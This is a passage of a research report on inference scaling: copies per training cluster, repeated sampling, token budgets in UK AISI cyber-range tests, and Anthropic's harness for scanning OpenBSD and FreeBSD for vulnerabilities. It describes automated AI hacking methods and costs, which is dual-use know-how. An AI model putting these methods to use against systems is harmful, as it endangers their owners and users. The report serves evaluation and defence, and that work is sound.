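# What AI can do by running in very many copies, and how much that adds to its risks

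## Running a model many times: what it costs and what it can buy

People can get more out of artificial intelligence by building a better model or by running an existing one for longer, more often, or in more copies at once. Running a model more matters for risk because some harms involve many small tasks, such as searching thousands of programs for flaws or keeping up thousands of false identities online. How much of this work can be done just by adding copies depends on how the systems are built, what they cost to run, and what else the work needs.

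A large language model is a program that continues text. Its behaviour depends on numbers called weights or parameters, and the largest models have a trillion or more. Training, which happens once per model, produces these weights. The developer passes an enormous body of text through the model in batches and adjusts the weights a little after each one, so that the model predicts the text better. Inference is running the finished model to produce output, and inference compute is the chip time this uses. Models read and write in tokens, units of text that average roughly three quarters of an English word.

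A trained model's weights are a file that costs almost nothing to copy. An instance is one running copy of a model, working on its own stream of text. A developer who has paid for training once can start as many instances as there are chips to run them, and each has the same capabilities as the original. Many instances now work as agents, which means they act in steps and use tools, for example to run code or browse the web. A single harness, the ordinary software around the model, can start one instance or ten thousand, give them tasks and tools, and check their results.

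Who can run many copies of a model depends on who has its weights. The developers of most frontier models, the most capable models at a given date, keep the weights to themselves and sell access. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own chips, and the developer then cannot limit the number of copies or watch what they do. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. On tests of hacking skill, the gap in October 2026 was six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a series of short statistical notes from a research organisation that tracks AI trends.

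Inference also needs a different kind of hardware site from training. The chips in a large training run all work on the same weights and must combine their corrections at every step before starting the next, so developers pack them together and connect them with very fast links. Instances answering unrelated requests don't exchange any data. Frontier developers commonly train on tens of thousands of GPUs (the chips that do most AI work), while a deployed copy needs only a few dozen, as Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) note in *Train once, deploy many*, an Epoch AI essay. The Chinese developer DeepSeek serves its models in units of 32 GPUs for reading text and 144 for writing it, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025). Outsiders can come close to DeepSeek's throughput. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025)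 describes an open-source set-up that did so on 96 GPUs in a commercial cloud. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that much of the world's AI computing power is outside the top laboratories, and that its likely uses include running open-weight models.

### How many copies a training cluster can run

The chips that trained a model can run it afterwards. Lukas Finnveden's essay *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* (2023) gives a short calculation of how many copies they can run.

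Let N be the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and T the length of the training run in seconds. To process one token, the chips do about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so inference costs about 2N operations per token. (Many current models use only part of their parameters for each token, and N then counts that part.) Training includes this forward pass and adds a backward pass, which works out how each weight should change. The backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward one, Finnveden notes, which brings training to about 6N operations per token and 6ND for the whole run. A cluster that finishes in T seconds therefore performs 6ND/T operations a second. Dividing by the cost of one token of inference gives its capacity for running the model:

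(6ND / T) ÷ 2N = 3D / T tokens per second.

A developer might train a model on 15 trillion tokens in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Three times 15 trillion, divided by 7.8 million, is about 5.8 million tokens a second. At 50 tokens a second per stream, which is several times faster than a person reads, that is about 115,000 streams at once.

The size of the model drops out of the formula because a larger model takes more computation to run but also needs more chips to train in the same time, and the two effects cancel. That leaves the amount of training text and the speed at which the cluster processed it. Developers who follow the scaling rule in Finnveden's essay, about 20 training tokens per parameter, give larger models more text, so the number of copies rises with the size of the model. Training a model of 100 trillion parameters for a year under this rule would require enough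 chips to then run it at 200 million tokens a second. For the largest training run that a quarter of the world's AI chips could have completed in a year, at the stock of chips he assumed, Finnveden estimated 23 million tokens a second, or roughly 500,000 streams.

A longer training run would lower the number. Spread over nine months, the 15 trillion tokens imply about 1.9 million tokens a second. But better chips and methods arrive in the meantime, so developers don't want to train for too long, and Epoch AI puts the longest sensible run at about nine months. A developer who needs a lot of training done within that limit has to own or rent many chips, and still has them when the run ends.

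For writing text, 3D/T is an upper bound. The formula assumes that chips do arithmetic as steadily in inference as in training. This is nearly true when a model reads a prompt, because the chips can process all the tokens in parallel. But a model writes one token at a time, and the chips have to fetch the weights from memory again for each one. In the simplest case in *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025), the time per token is either the fetching time or the arithmetic time, whichever is longer. Operators therefore generate many streams of text together, so that one fetch of the weights serves all of them. The gain is limited because each stream also has its own store of intermediate results, which grows with the length of the text and which the chips must read for every token.

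DeepSeek's own figures provide a check on the formula. The company trained DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 GPUs, at 3.7 days per trillion, according to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). From this, the formula gives a ceiling of about 9.4 million tokens a second. In actual service, each GPU of this type reads 4,026 tokens a second and writes 1,850, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*. For 2,048 GPUs, that is 8.2 million for reading and 3.8 million for writing, so the ceiling is almost exact for reading but about two and a half times the actual rate for writing. Operators can exceed this ceiling by storing the results for text that recurs in many requests, which more than doubles DeepSeek's reading speed, or by running the model at lower numerical precision than it had in training.

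The same chips can generate less text for agents than for short exchanges, because agents carry long histories of files, commands and results. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that 3.4 million recent Nvidia chips running one large open-weight model could write 20 billion tokens a second if each request had 8,000 tokens to read and 1,000 to write. With 128,000 tokens to read, the estimate fell to 500 million, one-fortieth as many. Hardware that can run 115,000 streams may therefore support far fewer than 115,000 agents. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis has begun to measure agent capacity directly by replaying real coding sessions and counting how many agents a system can sustain per megawatt of power.

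A stream is also not equivalent to a human worker. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimated about 7 million "digital workers" by comparing the tokens that AI systems process in a day with the tokens a person gets through in a day of reading, thinking and writing. The estimate holds only for tasks that the models can already do, and all 7 million may be no use on any other task.

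### Four ways to spend extra inference

One way to use a large supply of chip time is to have a model make many separate attempts at the same problem and keep the best. This is called parallel compute, because the attempts run at the same time and none has to wait for another. It helps only if the operator has a verifier, which is anything that can distinguish a correct output from a wrong one, such as a proof checker, a test suite or a check that an input really crashes a program. With a good verifier, a model that succeeds once in a thousand tries is useful, and experiments have measured large gains of this kind.

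The same chip time can instead go to many targets, such as a thousand different programs or a thousand different people, with one attempt at each. Each success then adds to the total, so doubling the chip time roughly doubles the number of successes as long as targets of similar difficulty remain. A low success rate per target may not matter to an attacker who does not care which attempts succeed.

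Serial compute means working longer on each attempt. One instance spends more tokens on reasoning, tries something, looks at the result and continues from there, so later steps can build on earlier ones in a way that separate attempts cannot. The philosopher Toby Ord writes in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) that the gains are largest where answers are objectively checkable and where the task would take a person a long time. At 50 tokens a second, a million tokens take five and a half hours, and extra chips can shorten this only up to a point. Spreading one copy over more GPUs cuts the time spent fetching weights but adds communication delay between them, and Erdil shows that beyond a certain number of chips the model gets slower. It is therefore much easier to use a large stock of chips to run many copies than to run one very fast copy.

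Finally, several agents can work on one task as an agent team. They split the work, exchange messages or files and build on one another's results. If the task can be divided, a team can in principle finish sooner than a single agent by working on the parts in parallel, unless coordination takes up the time saved.

Finnveden expected that systems would make up for modest ability by thinking at length, delegating subtasks and generating huge numbers of candidate solutions. He saw this as hopeful for safety, because if capable work first comes from many small, fairly ordinary steps, people can follow them. A later reviewer of the essay objected that reasoning models, which developers train to think at length before answering, had shown that extra inference can improve the quality of work as well as increase its quantity. Finnveden replied that a lot of mediocre thinking may still be as useful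 as better thinking. But he conceded that OpenAI's o3 model might involve enough training on whole chains of reasoning to undermine part of this hope, since such training can produce reasoning that is suited more to achieving the outcome than to being read by people.

### More copies or more compute per copy

Running more copies of a model leaves less chip time for each copy. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has estimated that the cluster behind a frontier model could run "millions" of copies of it. Ord points out that this number falls if the model performs well only with a large compute budget for each task. If each copy needs 100 times the compute, the same chips can run only one hundredth as many copies. In the example above, the chip time for 115,000 streams would cover about 1,150 tasks at full strength. Equivalently, the same number of copies could run at one hundredth the speed,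 since the total work done per day is the same.

A thief who steals the weights of such a model, or a group that downloads an open-weight one, still has to pay for all the inference, so the weights alone are worth less to anyone who wants to operate on a large scale. The effect is the opposite for someone with a handful of very hard tasks, because a weaker model with a huge inference budget for each task may now be good enough, as Ord also notes. Substituting inference for training also causes problems for laws that single out models by their training compute. The substitution has limits. Ord equates ten times the inference with three to ten times the training compute, and says the gains often level off after a few factors of ten.

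Erdil and Besiroglu turn the exchange between training and inference into an argument about growth. They make two assumptions. With a given model, twice the inference compute yields twice the output, because twice as many copies do twice as much work. And a developer who cuts training compute by a factor x can restore the old output by raising inference compute by x^c, where c is some constant. Apply the exchange all the way down to a single unit of training compute, and output must be proportional to

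inference compute × (training compute)^c.

Erdil and Besiroglu put c at around 1, with substantial uncertainty. Ord's range implies a value between 1 and about 2, but it rests on earlier Epoch AI work, so it is hardly independent. If c is 1, doubling either inference compute or training compute doubles output, and doubling both quadruples it. Even if c is 0.5, doubling both multiplies output by 2.8. Economists call this increasing returns to scale, and it arises because the cost of training is spread over every copy. A human workforce can't spread its training this way, since each new worker has to be educated separately.

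The argument only needs the exchange to hold while training and inference compute stay within some range of each other. The essay accepts that even this breaks down eventually, because beyond some amount, more training doesn't improve performance on a given task. It also sets aside falling prices for the output. For this report, the argument's weaker point is its assumption that output doubles when the number of copies doubles. That assumption fits well when the extra copies work on more targets, but badly when they repeat attempts at one problem, because a second solution to a solved problem adds nothing. Whether it fits agent teams is an open question.

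### A better model or more runs

The same algebra shows why it is so hard to tell whether a gain comes from a better model or from more inference compute. In the essay's example, one company doubles its inference compute, another doubles its training compute, and their output is identical, so nobody could tell from the results alone which company had the better model. In practice, model quality and inference compute also rise together. In an OpenAI comparison that Ord cites, o3 used 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model, so its higher scores reflect both a stronger model and a far larger compute budget. These budgets keep growing. Epoch AI reported in late 2026 that the world's capacity for running agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, and that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents had recently been doubling about every month. Better models also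 make better use of a large budget, so part of the gain comes from the combination.

A clean test would vary the number of runs of the same model, or compare different models at the same spending. An account of a single operation with a single model does neither, but three questions can partly separate the effect of the number of copies from that of the model's quality. Would one run of the same model have achieved the same result? If so, the extra copies added little beyond speed or reach. Would more runs of a weaker model have achieved it? If so, keeping the best models out of the wrong hands gives less protection than it seems to. Which input was the bottleneck, meaning the one that limits the result once the others are plentiful? It may be compute or the quality of the model, but it may also be a way to check results, access to the targets, or the attention of the people who have to act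 on the output.

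## Two experiments on extra attempts: repeated sampling and larger token budgets

Two groups of researchers have kept a model fixed and changed only how much it runs. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave language models up to 10,000 separate attempts at each problem. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published several studies of what models can do when a single attempt may use far more tokens than usual.

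### Ten thousand attempts at one problem

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, because the software running it draws each token at random from the probabilities the model assigns. Brown and colleagues relied only on this randomness to vary the attempts. Every attempt at a problem started from the same prompt and used nothing from the other attempts. The problems came from five collections: school-level word problems (GSM8K), harder mathematics problems (MATH), statements to prove in the proof-checking language Lean (MiniF2F), programming contests (CodeContests) and real bug reports from software projects (SWE-bench Lite). The models had 10,000 attempts at each problem except the bug reports. They had 250 attempts at each of those, and each attempt was a whole session of reading and editing code.

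The measure was coverage, the share of problems that at least one of k attempts solves, which researchers also write as pass@k. To estimate it for one problem, Brown and colleagues generated N attempts, counted the number c that were correct, and worked out how often a random selection of k from the N would contain no correct one:

pass@k = 1 − (N − c choose k) / (N choose k)

"N choose k" is the number of ways to pick k items out of N. If 2 of 10 attempts are correct, 56 of the 120 possible selections of three contain neither correct attempt, so pass@3 is 53%. Coverage is the average pass@k over all the problems.

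Extra attempts raised coverage on all five collections. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open-weight model, fixed 15.9% of the bugs in SWE-bench Lite with one attempt at each and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time, which combined two stronger closed models, fixed 43%. Some of the smallest models improved the most. Gemma-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, solved 0.02% of the programming-contest problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. Pythia-160M, less than a tenth of that size, went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH. The 57% probably overstates the model's ability, since only the final answer is checked and 10,000 attempts give it many chances to guess correctly.

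Brown and colleagues tested eight Pythia models, with up to 12 billion parameters, on the programming contests, but none solved a single problem in 10,000 attempts. The researchers suspect that Pythia's training text contained too little code.

### Why the average rises so slowly

Suppose a model solves a given problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. All k attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

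1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.02, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but the chance of at least one success is 64% in 50 attempts and 95% in 150. If p is 0, more attempts don't help. Brown and colleagues point out that p is never exactly zero for a model that assigns some probability to every possible text. But a chance of one in a trillion is too small to be useful on any realistic budget. Pythia's 10,000 failed attempts at a problem show only that p is probably below 0.03%.

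The formula greatly overestimates coverage if p is an average over many problems. DeepSeek's average of 15.9% would imply 99% coverage after 25 attempts, but its actual coverage after 250 attempts was 56%. Gemma-2B's average of 0.02% would imply 86% coverage after 10,000 attempts, twelve times what it achieved.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained the discrepancy. On any single problem the failure rate falls exponentially with the number of attempts. Over a whole collection, Brown and colleagues had found something much slower, which often comes close to a power law:

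−log(coverage) ≈ a × k^(−b), with constants a and b.

When coverage is high, the left side nearly equals the share of problems still unsolved. If b is 0.3, for example, making ten times as many attempts only halves that share.

The average falls slowly because of the hardest problems. Suppose half the problems in a collection have a p of 0.5 and the other half have a p of 0.001. After ten attempts, the model has almost certainly solved each easy problem but has a 99% chance of having failed on each hard one, so further progress depends entirely on the hard ones. A real collection also has problems at every level in between. Those still unsolved after k attempts are mostly the ones with a p below about 1/k, so the average falls only as fast as the share of such problems shrinks.

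This can be made exact. Let f(p) describe how the problems are spread over values of p, and suppose that f(p) is close to C × p^(b−1) when p is small. For small p, (1 − p)^k is nearly e^(−kp). The average failure rate after many attempts is therefore

∫ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp ≈ C ∫ e^(−kp) p^(b−1) dp = C × Γ(b) × k^(−b),

where Γ(b) is a number that depends on b but not on k. Each term in the sum falls exponentially, and the total follows a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse under mild conditions: a power law in the average requires this kind of spread near zero. They checked both parts on Brown's data for the Pythia models and 128 MATH problems. Each problem improved exponentially, and the values of p had the spread that the theorem requires.

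An evaluator can therefore estimate the spread of p from a smaller number of attempts and use it to forecast the results of many more, instead of making 10,000 attempts at every problem. On synthetic data, this needed between 100 and 10,000 times less compute than fitting the curve directly. The hardest problems determine how much the next 10,000 attempts will add, but the forecast rests on an assumption about them, because N attempts can't distinguish a chance of success far below 1/N from zero.

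### Finding the correct attempt

Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one attempt is correct. For Lean proofs and code, a proof checker or a set of tests can identify the correct attempt. Math word problems have no such verifier, so Brown and colleagues computed coverage by checking attempts against the answer key. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, coverage on the MATH benchmark rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.44% with 10,000.

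The researchers then tried three ways of choosing an answer without the answer key. The first takes the most common answer. The second takes the answer scored highest by a reward model, a separate model that scores answers. The third takes a vote weighted by those scores. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, the largest improvement from any of these methods in the share of problems answered correctly was from 40.50% to 41.41%. The extra 9,900 attempts had produced correct answers to many more problems, but the methods selected almost none of them.

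A vote can't find a rare correct answer, because further attempts add wrong answers in the same proportion. Brown and colleagues read the reasoning behind 105 GSM8K answers that matched the key and found it sound in over 90% of cases, even on problems the language model rarely got right. The reward model could in principle have used that reasoning to pick out correct answers, but it mostly failed to. Brown and colleagues also found one problem with a wrong answer key, which was the only problem that the larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct "failed" in all 10,000 attempts.

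Automatic tests have errors too. In SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of the problems had tests that could give different results for the same code. In CodeContests, 35 of the 122 problems that the researchers could check had tests that rejected at least one correct solution. Accepting bad code is more serious than rejecting good code, which only wastes attempts, when correct attempts are rare. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 is correct and the tests pass one wrong attempt in 1,000. Ten thousand attempts then yield about eleven that pass, of which one is correct. A million attempts yield about 1,100 that pass, with the same proportion correct, so using more chip time leaves someone with more solutions to sort.

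### Five cheap attempts against one expensive attempt

With a good verifier, running a weak model many times can cost less than running a strong model once. Brown and colleagues ran three models on SWE-bench Lite with the same harness and compared them using prices at the time.

| Model | Attempts per bug | Bugs fixed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 | 29.6% | $10.80 |
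| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.0% | $39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.7% | $51 |

The two stronger models would also have improved with more attempts, so the price comparison doesn't show that DeepSeek had caught up in ability. Prices also include the seller's margin. Brown and colleagues also compared two sizes of Llama-3 by counting arithmetic operations instead of price. For the same amount of computation, the 8-billion-parameter model had higher coverage than the 70-billion-parameter model on all three mathematics collections, but the larger model almost always did better on programming contests.

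Within a family of models, the coverage curves have roughly the same shape when plotted against the logarithm of the number of attempts, but weaker models' curves start further to the right. This suggests that a weaker model needs a roughly fixed multiple of a stronger model's attempts to reach any given coverage. If the multiple is 20 and each attempt costs a thirtieth as much, the weaker model is cheaper. For Pythia on programming contests, the multiple was too large for any number of attempts in the experiment to make up the difference.

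### Longer attempts on simulated networks

AISI mostly used the extra tokens serially, on a single long attempt. Models can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when the history grew too long, the harness replaced the older part with a summary the model had written.

The longest tasks were cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model has to attack without human help. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models from August 2024 to February 2026 on two ranges, a 32-step attack on a company network and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. An operator needs no technical skill to raise the budget, as long as they can pay for the tokens.

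Better models helped much more than larger budgets. With 10 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o from August 2024 completed an average of 1.7 steps on the company network, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026 completed 9.8. AISI found that performance rises by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in tokens, so a larger budget could hardly have closed this gap. If the first tenfold increase had raised GPT-4o's average by 59%, or about one step, the model would have needed eight such increases, or about 100 million times the budget, to catch up.

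Human experts would need roughly 20 hours to finish the company network, which AISI named The Last Ones. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished it on fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that, with up to 100 million tokens, a later version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. If GPT-5.5 has a 30% chance per attempt, five attempts give it an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. But the test networks had no active defenders, so a failed attempt only used up tokens. On a real network, it might alert someone and make the remaining attempts harder.

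AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the AI security company Irregular, covers shorter exercises in which the model must find a hidden piece of text. Finding the text proves success, so each task has a built-in verifier. Each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. About 8% of the tasks took between 10 and 50 million tokens to solve. The average run with a 50-million-token limit cost around $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60.

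Longer attempts aren't always cheaper, however. Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of successes. On hard tasks, this cost first fell as the token limit rose, because very short attempts rarely succeed. It then rose because more of the money went to attempts in which the model had already made a fatal mistake or was following a dead end. An operator who can find the limit with the lowest cost per success would spend least by stopping each attempt there and starting a new one.

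The budget also changes how capable a model appears. AISI measures capability by time horizon, which is how long a task can be, in a human expert's working time, for a model to have an 80% chance of completing it. At the current frontier, AISI estimates a horizon on short cyber tasks of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour estimate is less certain because the longest task in the collection takes 12 hours and only six take eight hours or more.

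Long tasks need large budgets even when everything goes well. For each of 289 cyber and software tasks, AISI took the successful run that used the fewest tokens, and found that the number of tokens grew with human working time to the power of 0.7 to 1.0. A task ten times as long therefore takes five to ten times as many tokens. Work that takes a person a minute takes a model thousands of tokens, an hour's work takes millions and a week's work takes billions. If the budget had been the only obstacle, 20 times the tokens should have made the time horizon at least 20 times as long. It grew only sevenfold, so something else probably stopped the models on longer tasks too, although a collection whose longest tasks take 12 hours can't be used to measure horizons much beyond that.

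### Where extra tokens add little

The gains do not extend to every kind of task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five tests outside hacking, with budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. A model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. The test software reported whether each answer was right in half the attempts and only confirmed receipt in the other half.

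On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, increasing the budget from the usual 1 million tokens to 10 million raised scores by an average of 11.7 percentage points, though the sample had only twelve problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields, going from 64,000 tokens to 5 million added 11.9 points. Scores on two tests of software work rose by only 0.3 and 1.3 points, but the usual budgets for those tests were already in the millions of tokens.

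On HealthBench, where models respond to medical conversations and are scored on doctors' criteria, all six models' scores levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. Raising the limit to 10 million added 0.3 points. The models had no tools and nothing to experiment with. Even when the harness gave them a score after each answer, the gain was only 0.5 points. McFadyen and colleagues caution that the set-up or the automatic grader may partly explain these small gains.

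Feedback made the biggest difference on Humanity's Last Exam. Models that could submit again gained 25.2 points over their first answer with feedback on which answers were wrong, and 9.3 points without it. A person who asks an open expert question usually can't provide such feedback, but an attacker gets it automatically by running a program and seeing whether it gains access.

### One long attempt or ten short ones

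McFadyen and colleagues also used their data to compare serial and parallel use of the same total number of tokens. They either let one attempt use all the tokens or split them equally among ten attempts, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. The table below gives average success rates at each test's full budget.

| Test | One long attempt | Ten short attempts | Total tokens at which ten short attempts pull ahead |
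|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |

The scoring method explains much of why HealthBench has the largest gain here even though longer attempts hardly helped. For this comparison, McFadyen and colleagues counted the best of ten attempts, and treated any answer above a middling score as a success. A real user would have to know which of the ten to trust, and Brown's experiment had the same problem on MATH. In a further check, McFadyen and colleagues scored only a model's first or last answer. HealthBench results fell more than any others, because models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

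On the tests that require using tools over many steps, splitting the budget ten ways helped much less, and only once each share was large enough for the model to make progress. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, the model has an 80% chance of getting each one right, and one mistake ends the run. The model then has a 0.8^32, or 0.08%, chance of completing the attack. Three separate runs raise this to 0.24%. If the model can instead notice a failed step and try it up to three times, its chance of success is 99.2% on each step and 77% on the whole attack. Retrying steps uses at most three times the tokens of a single complete run, about the same as three separate runs, but it requires a model that recognises its own failures and keeps track of where it is.

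AISI reports that, until late 2025, many older models levelled off early as token budgets grew because they lost track of the state of their work and couldn't recover from errors. As models improved, separate restarts became less useful. On all five tests in the comparison by McFadyen and colleagues, newer models gained less than older ones from splitting the budget across several attempts. On FrontierMath, three of the newest models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. Six models and twelve problems are limited evidence of a trend, but the direction was the same on every test.

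### When compute replaces a better model and when it multiplies one

Brown's results suggest that extra compute can substitute for a better model, while AISI's results suggest that it is most useful to those who already have one. Both can be true because reliability and reach are different. McFadyen and colleagues use reliability for how often a model solves a task that it can solve at all, and reach for the share of tasks it can solve. More attempts make up for a weaker model's small p on tasks it solves unreliably, but not for a p close to zero on tasks outside its reach.

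Newer models had greater reach on all six collections in the analysis and greater reliability on all but HealthBench. On hacking, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, the increase in reach was concentrated on the harder tasks. Token savings on tasks that models could already solve were less consistent. The greater reach explains why a large budget widens the gap between an old and a new model. Both use the extra tokens, but the new one has more tasks within reach to use them on. The boundary of reach is approximate. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within reach if at least two attempts solved it, so a task with a p of 2% would usually fall outside, even though a few hundred attempts would solve it.

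A cheap model given many tokens can substitute well for a more expensive one on tasks that both can do. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) compared models on 39 hacking challenges under different spending limits. DeepSeek v4 Flash, a cheap open-weight model, solved 76.1% with a limit of $0.80 per challenge and 86.4% with a limit of $2.10. Claude Opus 4.8, which is far more expensive, solved 76.2% with the $2.10 limit. It refused to continue in about 4% of its attempts, too few to explain the difference. But GPT-5.5 solved 94.1%, and it cost less per solved challenge than DeepSeek did at the higher limit ($1.16 compared with $1.45). DeepSeek made about 145 tool calls per challenge, compared with 21 for GPT-5.5.

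Extra spending barely helped on defensive work. Kassianik and colleagues had the same models investigate a recorded break-in by searching security logs. Doubling DeepSeek's spending limit from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score from 73.0% to 73.9%, while Opus 4.8 scored 93.9% at the lower limit. In a hacking challenge, the model finds out when it has succeeded, but an investigator has to judge which records matter and when the investigation is complete. If this result holds more widely, cheap compute helps attackers more than the people investigating their attacks. The evidence for that is thin, since it comes from one old public exercise and the models could answer some of the questions without looking at the logs.

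The benefit of further training can also be measured in tokens. *FC-SWE* (2026) describes a method that trains coding agents to recover from failed attempts. To solve half of a set of software tasks, the trained model needed about 3.15 million tokens per task and the original model 8.22 million. To solve 60%, they needed 5.08 and 13.57 million. The original model could therefore make up for the missing training at both levels by using about 2.6 or 2.7 times as many tokens. But it was nearing its limit, and after 11 attempts it had solved 61.1% of the tasks, compared with 70.7% for the trained model.

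On long attacks, models differ enough in price that an attacker might choose to run a cheap one many times. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a cyber-range run of 100 million tokens costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks, V4-Pro roughly matched Opus 4.5, which is priced similarly to Opus 4.6. But on the cyber range The Last Ones, V4-Pro got less far on average than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had leveled off well before the end in an earlier AISI test. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

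An attacker could run V4-Pro 71 times for the price of one Opus run. AISI ran each model only ten times, which is too few to show whether any of those 71 attempts would succeed. A model with a 5% chance of success per run would more likely than not fail all ten, but would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in 71. V4-Pro's real chance per run is probably far lower, because it usually stopped so early. AISI also couldn't tell whether the models stalled because they lacked the skill for a particular step or because they couldn't sustain a long plan. More attempts might get past an occasional lapse in planning, but they wouldn't help a model that lacks a necessary skill.

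AISI has since tested models on a harder range, Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that, with cyber safeguards off, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while its successors GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy 12 times out of 12, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The newer model was both more capable and cheaper, so using the weaker one would have saved no money. With a success rate this high, a second copy working on the same network adds almost nothing, and an operator with spare chips would do better to point it at a different network.

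## Scanning whole operating systems: a frontier model against many runs of small ones

In AISI's tests, a model attacks a small simulated network. An operating system has millions of lines of code, and someone searching it for flaws doesn't know where they are or whether any remain. A model can miss a flaw because it never examines the right code, or because it examines that code and doesn't recognise the flaw. In April 2026 a public dispute began over whether this work needs a frontier model or whether cheap models can do it if they read enough code.

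On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. Anthropic gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, so that they could fix important software before attackers had a similar model, and committed up to $100 million in usage credits. The company claimed that the model had already found thousands of zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers), almost entirely without human steering.

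### How Anthropic searched

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple harness. The harness started copies of the model in sealed-off environments, each with a program and its source code, and prompted each copy to find a vulnerability. A copy would read the code, guess where a flaw might be and run the program to test the guess. It then either reported a vulnerability with a demonstration or concluded that it had found none.

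Copies with identical instructions tend to find the same flaws, so the harness assigned each one a different file to concentrate on. Before the search, the model rated every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defines constants would get a 1, and one that processes data from the internet might get a 5. The copies started with the highest-rated files and worked down. At the end, another copy checked each report and removed those about trivial flaws. Rating the files saves money if the model does it well, but the search will miss a flaw in a low-rated file if the budget runs out before a copy gets to it.

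OpenBSD is a free operating system with a reputation for security. About a thousand runs on it cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw in the code that handles network connections. It combines mistakes that are harmless separately but together let a remote attacker crash the machine. The run that found it cost less than $50, though nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. One copy was enough once it was working on the right file, and most of the money was spent on the search. We can't tell from one success how often a run on that file would find the flaw.

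Over several hours, the same harness scanned hundreds of files in the kernel, or core, of FreeBSD, another free operating system. It found a 17-year-old flaw in the code for sharing files over a network. The code copied incoming data into a fixed amount of space without checking that it would fit, a common mistake called a buffer overflow. Here, with no human help after the first request, Mythos Preview also wrote a working exploit, a program that uses the flaw to take control of the machine.

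Most of the flaws in the write-up are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory it should be using. The tool AddressSanitizer is a nearly perfect verifier for these, because it detects such an error as soon as it occurs in a test run. All 112 Firefox flaws that Anthropic had earlier reported with Claude Opus 4.6 turned out to be real. Logic flaws, such as a login check that a user can bypass, have no comparable verifier.

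Contractors who reviewed 198 reports agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. But nobody outside Anthropic knows how many false positives (reported findings that aren't real) the model produced before filtering. The published examples may therefore be unrepresentative, as Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* argues. Outsiders couldn't check most of the other findings either, because software makers had fully patched fewer than 1% of them and Anthropic withheld the details of the rest.

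### Small models on code that someone had already picked out

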